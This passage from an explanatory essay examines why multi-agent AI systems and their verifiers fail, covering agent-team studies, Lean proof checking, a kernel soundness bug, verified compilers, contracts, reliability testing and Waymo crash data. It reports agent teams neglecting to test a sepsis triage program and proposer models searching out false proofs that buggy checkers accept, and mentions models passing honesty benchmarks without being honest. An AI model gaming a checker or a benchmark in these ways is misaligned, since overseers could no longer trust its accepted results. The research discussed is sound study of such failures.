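Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined what goes wrong inside teams in more detail. Six experts read 150 traces, each averaging more than 15,000 lines, and worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. The kinds fall into three groups:

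- Faults in the system's design made up about 44% of the failures. They include repeating steps, departing from the task's requirements and not recognising that the task is finished.
- Misalignment between agents accounted for about 32%. Examples are acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking, and drifting away from the task.
- Poor checking made up the remaining 24% or so, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

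In one trace, a supervising agent needed to log in to a phone service. The agent in charge of the phone knew what form the username had to take but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, so the task failed. Both agents wrote in ordinary English, so a standard message format would not have solved the problem. Cemri and colleagues think agents need to get better at judging what other agents know.

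Yet failures like this were fairly rare. Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification together made up less than a tenth of the total. The most common failure in the second group was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also occur in a single agent. The study did not run single agents on the same tasks, so its percentages cannot show how many failures came from connecting the agents.

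Tests on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, show that design matters. The chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same model, and adding a check against the overall aim of the task raised it by 15.6%. Many failures remained. The models studied were mostly from the GPT-4o generation, so some of the most common faults, such as repeating a step, may be rarer now.

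### A problem that is nobody's job

Newer models can still make worse decisions in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. These goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

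A single agent usually put more weight on catching cases than a team did. The team had a project manager, who divided the program into eight modules, and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models and five points or less with two others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another.

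Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Programmers on the team were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, only four points of that advantage remained.

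That strongly supports the explanation on this task. However, the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the explanation fitted only one model consistently.

The researchers tried having the programmers review each other's work, appointing separate reviewers, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole program. None of these reliably closed the gap, so the carrier's rule that anyone may stop a landing did not carry over easily to these agents. The most effective remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the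 work. This combination brought the teams back to the single agents' level on the sepsis task. It did the same on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points short.

The experiment measured a choice between two goals, since a team that caught fewer cases also saved money. But an assembly could make an ordinary mistake in the same way. If the reader, extractor, calculator and writer each check only their own work, none will detect that the growth figure has the wrong sign.

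### Agents with different users

The agents in all these teams worked towards one goal, but agents in a network like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe may serve different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such systems with those Cemri and colleagues studied, and lists some failures that arise only when agents have separate users or private information.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when such agents have to share something. In each of 77 scenarios, it compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which each person had an agent. The coordinator achieved better results overall in all four settings.

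In one setting, groups of people sent their agents to fill in a shared food order or travel booking, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The requester's agent nearly always passed the request on, and in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent it to the agent that completed the purchase. Although every agent had acted reasonably, the purchasing agent had received the request before completing the purchase in only 47% to 67% of runs, because messages could arrive too late.

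A program that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages solved much of this problem. In reruns of failed episodes with Claude Opus 5, the agents honoured the request 46% of the time without changes and 73% of the time with the block. Allowing only a lead agent to complete the purchase raised the rate to just 47%.

More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could only read shared notes, and 70% when they could also message each other. The most effective change was a set of instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, which raised the messaging teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from incomplete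 instructions.

### Faults that grow with the number of connections

If faults in connections are mostly design mistakes, engineers can remove them one by one. If each connection carries some risk that nobody can remove, large assemblies have a more serious problem. Among *n* components, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 6 for four components, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose that each connection fails independently once in 1,000 jobs. If all hundred components exchange messages with one another, every connection will work in only 0.7% of jobs. But if one of the hundred is an orchestrator and the others communicate only with it, there are 99 connections, and all of them will work in 91% of jobs. The number of connections can therefore grow much faster than the number of components, but it need not. Simon's hierarchies keep it low in the same way.

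There is some evidence that the costs of coordination do grow faster than the team. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the number of turns rose roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where *n* is the number of agents, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. This formula rests mainly on teams of no more than four agents, and its predictions for larger ones are extrapolations. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Hybrid teams, which have the most kinds of connection, also had the highest rate of coordination failures.

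Paliskara and colleagues studied larger teams, including a setting in which four to sixteen researchers each had an agent that could run jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. In teams of four agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. With GPT-5.6-sol the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline. Adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams with a lead agent did better than the coordinator when there were four or eight researchers, but not when there were sixteen.

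None of these experiments measured how often an individual connection fails as a system grows. They show that communication takes more resources and suggest that coordination becomes harder, but they don't establish that each connection carries a risk that design cannot reduce. The evidence that design can remove faults is much stronger, because design changes repeatedly improved results with the same model.

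Some of those changes are very simple, such as giving each agent a different number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents separately chose which resource to use, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Different numbers raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another. Giving all nine agents the same number brought no such gain. The different numbers led agents with otherwise identical information to choose differently, much as varied components make fewer correlated errors. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received.

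Engineers can also prevent some faults before the system runs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes typed interfaces, which specify what each component accepts and produces, so that software can block connections between components that don't match. If the extractor had to label every figure with its year, the calculator could not confuse the order. However, typed interfaces would not have given the clinic's agents the instruction to book urgent patients the same day, and Banu accepts that only tests can show how well components behave together.

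Perrow's pessimism is still partly justified, because the right remedy was hard to predict. A lead agent helped with the sepsis program and the computing budget but not with the shared orders. Messages between agents were useful in some settings and harmful in the clinic. Researchers learned which changes worked by running the same task dozens of times and observing the failures, which is practical in a simulated clinic but not in a real one.

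## Proofs, tests and other checks on components' work

An engineer who cannot prevent a component's mistakes may still be able to keep them from reaching the rest of the system. One component proposes answers, and a more reliable one, the verifier, accepts or rejects them. This arrangement suits AI because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but any computer can multiply the proposed factors together and compare the result with the original number.

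### What a check is worth

Suppose a component gets one answer in ten right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts nine of the 900 wrong ones. So 90 of the 99 accepted answers, or about 91%, are right.

In general, let *p* be the probability that a proposed answer is right, *a* the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer, and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An answer is right and accepted with probability *pa*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

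pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Reducing *b* helps far more than increasing *a*. If the verifier in the example accepted every right answer, the 91% would rise only to 92%. If it accepted just one wrong answer in a million, the figure would be 99.999%. With *a* fixed at 0.9, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

| Proposer is right | *b* = 10% | *b* = 1% | *b* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
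| Half the time | 90% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| One time in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99.999% |
| One time in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 99.9% |

Harder tasks need a more accurate verifier, because the proposer is right less often. If the proposer is right only once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers lets through about 11 of them for every right one.

A single value of *b* can also hide a weakness, because a verifier may catch most errors of one kind and none of another. Suppose the financial assistant checks that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus shareholders' equity. A misread digit will nearly always make the check fail. But if the extractor takes every figure from last year's column, the check will pass, because last year's accounts balanced too. For that error *b* is 1, so the assistant needs a different check, such as comparing the column's heading with the filing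 date.

### Trying again until something passes

A rejected answer wastes only the computation that produced it, so the proposer can try again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, describes the enthusiasm for this method at the time. Researchers had found that the share of tasks with at least one right answer grew predictably as a model generated more answers, even when the number of answers increased by several orders of magnitude. A perfect verifier would pick out a right answer whenever there was one. For programming and reasoning, however, most of the available verifiers accepted some wrong answers. These were unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs with known results, and language models acting as judges.

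Repeated attempts can make this problem much worse. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never right on the other half, so it is right 10% of the time overall. With the verifier from the first example, 91% of the answers accepted at the first attempt are right. If the model instead keeps trying each task until the verifier accepts an answer, 96% of the accepted answers on the easier tasks are right, but none are right on the others, because the model eventually produces a wrong answer that passes. Overall, only 48% of the accepted answers are right.

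Models have become much better at programming since 2024, which raises *p* and shrinks the set of tasks they can never do. The remedies are still to limit the number of attempts or to find a better verifier. If *b* were one in a million and the model stopped after 100 attempts, the verifier would accept a wrong answer on only about one in 10,000 of the tasks the model can never do.

### Proofs that a computer can check

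Mathematics has the best verifiers. In a proof written for the program Lean, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each one. Whether the steps in the finished proof follow doesn't depend on how the model found them, even if it guessed, hallucinated or failed a hundred times first.

OpenAI has used this arrangement on famous problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company asked an internal model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. They include a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as scheduling, where finding the best solution takes too long and people settle for an approximate one. The proof implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can give even slightly better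 approximations than the standard methods for many of these problems.

On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on in hundreds of papers. The hypothesis was that any method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the conditions in a certain kind of logical formula can all hold at once, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day.

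Most of the earlier manuscripts did not have such a check. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that 127 had machine-checkable code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. This is weak evidence that Lean works, because even if the 127 had been faulty at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about an even chance that none of them would be withdrawn. The way Lean's kernel checks proofs is a better reason to trust the 127.

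*Hilbert* (2025) describes a system that combines two models with Lean. A general model reasons about a problem in ordinary language, and a model trained to write Lean proofs turns the pieces of that reasoning into code for Lean to check. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B as the prover, the system solved 242 of the 244 test problems (99.2%) in miniF2F, a collection of school competition mathematics. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reasoner, it solved 90.8%.

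The 99.2% is the share of problems the system solved, not the share of its answers that were right. On the other two problems it produced no accepted proof, so nobody received a false one. This is much better than sending the client a wrong report, as the financial assistant does when it fails. But the verifier did not enable the system to find proofs. On the harder PutnamBench, Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b solved only 13.3% of the problems, about the same as Goedel-Prover correcting its own work.

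### When Lean checks a different proof

OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations in two forms, a paper for people to read and a version in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two and found that they did not match. In one lemma, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to bound the result, while the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the paper's argument is right, though they do not say that the paper is wrong.

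They show how this can happen with a much simpler example, the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it will tend to repair mistakes in this way, because Lean checks only whether the translated proof establishes the theorem.

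A mismatch between the paper's proof and the Lean proof does no harm to anyone who needs only the theorem. It matters in an assembly if another component uses an intermediate result from page 95 of the paper, since Lean may have checked only a weaker version. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result also differs from its paper. It establishes a slightly weaker time limit, which is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

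Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose, because resolving every ambiguity in it is harder than the halting problem. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean file. Somebody also has to read the theorem as stated in Lean and confirm that it is the one people wanted proved, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

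### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Lean is itself a program written by people, and it has had faults. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid disproof because the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the bug being reported. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any statement.

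A second checker, nanoda, also failed to catch the mistake, even though a different programmer had written it independently. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' finding that a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The proof put, in the place Lean did not check, an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

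On ordinary proofs, two checkers with unrelated bugs would very rarely fail together, so one could multiply their false-acceptance rates. That calculation no longer holds when the proposer searches for anything that will pass, as a strong model does when it has many attempts and a reward for each accepted proof, because the search may find a rare input that both checkers wrongly accept. The second checker, nanoda, still helped because the false proof needed two bugs instead of one, and an up-to-date version rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmers had copied that part of the design from Lean.

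### Verified programs

Engineers can also prove that software has certain properties. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so a fault in one can introduce errors into any program it translates. CompCert is a compiler for the language C with a machine-checked proof that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point without warning.

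CompCert's faults lay outside the proof. Six were in its unverified front end, which reads the programmer's code. One of these made a program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the specification, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one of the processor's instructions. CompCert's developers had correctly assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large.

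The developers then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and could not make it produce wrong code. All ten of the other compilers they tested did produce wrong code. Random tests can miss very rare faults, but this comparison is strong evidence that the proof helped prevent errors.

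The same pattern appeared in 2026 with lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had built. The agents had proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having a Claude agent look for weaknesses in the program, after removing the proofs and documentation so they wouldn't discourage it. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a bug in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which had no proofs, and another in the software that runs every Lean program.

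The theorem about lean-zip also shows how little a proven specification may require. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, so someone has to think of the other things a compression program should do and specify those too.

### Contracts between components

Proving each component correct does not make the whole system correct, as the Mars Polar Lander showed. Assume-guarantee contracts are the standard method for combining guarantees about components. A contract states the assumptions made about a component's inputs and the guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold.

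In the financial assistant, the reader could assume a complete and legible filing in English and guarantee accurate text with the tables intact. The extractor could assume such text and guarantee the revenue for each year, labelled with year and currency. The calculator could assume labelled figures and guarantee correct growth rates. If every component meets its contract, and each guarantee covers everything the next component assumes, the growth rates will be right for any filing that meets the reader's assumptions. Engineers can compare the guarantees with the assumptions before running anything. They can also replace the extractor without rechecking the rest of the system if the new one meets the same contract.

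Contracts need more care when components depend on each other in a loop. Suppose the writer can ask the extractor for extra figures, and each component's contract assumes the other is behaving correctly. Both could then go wrong without either breaking its contract. To rule this out, engineers prove that both start correctly, and that each stays correct for one more step whenever the other has been correct up to that point.

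Contracts can also allow for occasional failure. The probability that at least one contract fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If each of the assistant's four components breaks its contract in at most one report in 1,000, at most four reports in 1,000 will be wrong for that reason. For a hundred such components the limit rises to one in ten, so long chains remain a problem even with contracts.

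With a written contract, the lander's engineers would have had a good chance of noticing that the software's assumption about the touchdown sensors conflicted with their own tests. CompCert's developers relied on an unwritten contract with the assembler and were lucky that it held.

The greater difficulty with AI components is that nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always extract the right revenue. A program can enforce part of the contract by rejecting any figure that lacks a year or does not appear in the filing. But a verifier must check whether the figure is the right one, so that part depends on *b* again.

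### An error-correcting code made of agents

Contracts describe a system whose components do what they should, while *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) examines how much a network can still work out when many of its components return nothing. The paper treats proposers and verifiers like an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct lost parts of a message from the parts that arrive.

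In their theory, a task consists of many claims that are each true or false, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". One agent examines each claim and either gives the right answer or abstains. Verifiers then test small groups of claims together. The verifiers may time out, and messages between agents may get lost.

Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 wrongly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1). The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm their steps, and the agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain. One verifier tests steps 1, 2 and 3 together and reports a failure. Another tests steps 1 and 4 and reports a pass, so step 4 must be valid. A third, which should have tested steps 2, 3 and 4, times out. Since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the failure reported by the first verifier must come from step 3. The network has found the mistake even though the agent for that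 step abstained.

If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the failed test would have left steps 2 and 3 as suspects, and no number of further messages could have shown which was wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a cluster of unresolved steps a certificate-stopping set. Another test can separate the suspects. In this case, a test of steps 1 and 2 would pass, leaving only step 3. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that enough well-chosen tests will eliminate every stuck cluster up to any given size.

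In very large networks, there is often a sharp threshold between resolving nearly everything and getting stuck. The simplest case comes from ordinary error-correcting codes. Each verifier reports only whether the number of true claims in its group is odd or even, and no verifier times out or message goes missing. Suppose that each group has six claims and each claim belongs to three groups. A verifier can work out a claim if it knows the other five. If *x* is the probability that an agent's message leaves its claim unresolved, the verifier knows all five with probability (1 − x)⁵. An agent's next message to one verifier leaves the claim unresolved only if the agent originally abstained, with probability ε, and neither of the other two verifiers has worked it out. So after each round

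new x = ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)²

If 40% of the agents abstain, *x* falls slowly at first and then rapidly towards zero. If 45% abstain, it stops falling at about 0.36, and nearly a third of the claims remain unresolved however long the agents continue. The threshold between these outcomes is about 43%. A small improvement in the agents may therefore have almost no effect, or it may allow almost all the claims to be resolved, depending on whether it brings abstention below that threshold.

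Most real verifiers test whether every claim in a group is valid, which gives different equations. A pass shows that they all are, but a failure identifies the invalid one only if all the others are already known to be valid. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also prove that one overall failure rate cannot represent abstentions, failed verifiers and lost messages, so an engineer has to find out which of them is limiting the network.

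All of this assumes that no verifier ever certifies a falsehood. Suppose that the first verifier in the example wrongly passed steps 1, 2 and 3. The network would record step 3 as valid. If the verifier for steps 2, 3 and 4 then correctly reported a failure, and the one for steps 1 and 4 timed out, the network would mark step 4 as wrong, even though step 4 is correct and the mistake is in an earlier step.

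Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik leave such errors, and correlated failures, to later work. They define a correct claim as one that meets the system's own standard, so a faulty program that passes all its tests counts as correct. The theory therefore fits a network of Lean provers quite well, but it offers little insight into a network of language models that judge one another's reports, where the main danger is a confident wrong answer.

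### Work that only people can judge

Many valuable kinds of work have no equivalent of Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

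With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The scores also measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

Still, the formula shows why 60% accuracy is a problem. Suppose a verifier accepted 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, though judging one proposal is a different task from choosing between two. If one proposal in ten were good, only 14% of the proposals it accepted would be good. With the researchers' 77% accuracy, that share would rise to 27%, so even experts would need to do much more than read the proposals.

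Averages can make AI judges look better than they are. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 ranked pairs of scientific proposals in the same order as a human panel 80.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% for individual human reviewers. The purpose of judging is usually to pick the best proposal, but GPT-4.1 identified the panel's favourite only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the reviewers. Adding more judges may not help much, because models can share biases. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked several models to find the step at which an agent had gone wrong. One group of models tended to blame early steps, and the other blamed later steps or saw no mistake.

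AI does much better at research when its results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, all of which public benchmarks could measure. The agents' best methods reduced these behaviours significantly. However, a model may pass a benchmark without being honest in situations that the benchmark does not cover.

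### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) tries to extend proof beyond mathematics and software. Its approach combines a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantitative guarantee, that the AI system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The paper argues that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that developers should have to show that a system meets them once it exceeds some level of risk or capability. Its contributors, from universities and several AI organisations, think such guarantees could be feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

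This approach comes closest to the new foundation that sceptics ask for, but it is also an assembly. An unreliable AI can propose the plan or the program, and possibly even the proof, as long as the verifier is sound. The new requirement is a model of the world and a specification precise enough to reason about. People have to supply both, perhaps with help from AI.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system applies more strongly here. Rapaport replies that incomplete models are often good enough. That is a good defence of useful AI but a poor defence of guaranteed AI, because a proof does not cover anything its model leaves out. CompCert's specification omitted one limit on the size of a number, even though the processor's makers had documented it fully, and a model of city traffic would omit much more.

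A guarantee can still be useful if its conditions are narrow and somebody keeps checking that they hold. Engineers have good equations for tank pressure, so they might prove that an AI controller will keep the pressure below a limit as long as the valves and sensors work. But to prove that the financial assistant will never mislead an investor, they would need a precise definition of "mislead" that covered every report it might write.

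## How reliable the whole has to be

In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, an early computer he had designed, Turing defended the idea of an intelligent machine against an argument from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the job must fail to answer in some cases. According to the argument, a mathematician who gets stuck can look for new methods of proof and so ought to reach a decision about any formula eventually, which would mean that mathematicians can do something no machine can.

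Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He argued that its builders could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, he noted, but people give them another chance. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he concluded. He added that the theorems don't establish how intelligent a machine may be if it isn't claimed to be infallible.

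The theorems rule out a machine that always answers and is never wrong. They allow one that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, such as a system that releases only proofs that Lean accepts. They also set no minimum error rate, and the formulas on which a machine fails may never come up in ordinary work. Kalai and Vempala's bounds are more informative about error rates, though only for arbitrary facts. Turing did not think errors were harmless, and in the same lecture he recommended programming the computer to keep testing equations that ought to hold, and to stop and display which one had failed. The financial assistant's check that assets equal liabilities plus equity works the same way.

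Common definitions of general AI don't require infallibility either. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, and Voss uses a competent human. Such people make mistakes at nearly everything they do. For example, 21 of the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote failed at least once.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose somebody built a flawless system anyway. Testing could not show that it was flawless. By the series formula, a system that fails independently on each task with probability *p* has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure, so a system with faults can pass a long test by luck. To find out how bad it could be, look for the value of *p* at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

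(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes *n* tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate a clean run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound shrinks as *n* grows but never reaches zero. If the financial assistant produces 1,000 reports without a mistake, its failure rate is probably no higher than three in 1,000. To show that it fails at most once in a million reports, it would have to produce three million without a mistake. A single failure during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

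Even this much holds only if the test filings resemble those the clients will send, somebody recognises every mistake, and the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count must restart after any update to the extractor.

### A billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this target with the average success rates common in AI. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the target is met. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and 10,000 aircraft would take about 34 years.

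In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement for software that was ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

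Some engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by testing a program, fixing each bug as it appeared, and extrapolating from the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program would become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages, and the fitted curve implied that each further fix would cut it to about a quarter of its previous value. But flight software may process ten inputs a second, so to meet the requirement it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

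Redundancy does not solve the problem of measuring very low failure rates. Suppose two extractors each fail on one report in 100,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one report in ten billion. A tester could measure each extractor's failure rate fairly easily, but would need 30 billion reports without a joint failure to confirm the rate for the pair. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. An engineer therefore can't establish extreme reliability by testing components separately and multiplying their failure rates.

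Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. The financial assistant has this advantage, since it can process filings much faster than clients order reports. However, somebody must know the right figures for every test filing, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds.

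Aviation certifies software anyway, by treating physical failures and design errors differently. Engineers can measure how often a sensor or a circuit wears out, and calculate how often several will fail together. For design errors, they rely on how developers write and check the software. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or the rate at which testers find defects. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard requires developers to review the code, trace it to written requirements and test it, with stricter demands where a failure would do more harm.

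Johnson and Butler also call for formal proof in *Design for Validation*. They argue that proof and reliability analysis are practical only if engineers design the system for both, with few interacting components that affect one another's failures in simple ways. So the one-in-a-billion figure is a target for the aircraft, and nobody has measured whether the software meets it.

A language model is poorly suited to this kind of certification. No line of its code makes it treat a figure in brackets as a loss, so a reviewer has no code to trace to the requirement. An assembly could help by limiting what the model can do, for instance by putting a small conventional program between the model and the controls. Engineers could then certify that program by the usual methods, as long as it could recognise every dangerous command.

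### Waymo's 271 million miles

There is far more evidence about lower levels of reliability. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. For this it uses the crash reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

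Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group separate from Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*. Robotaxi companies had to report even light scrapes, which most drivers would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

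| Waymo miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271.3 million (Waymo's analysis) | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
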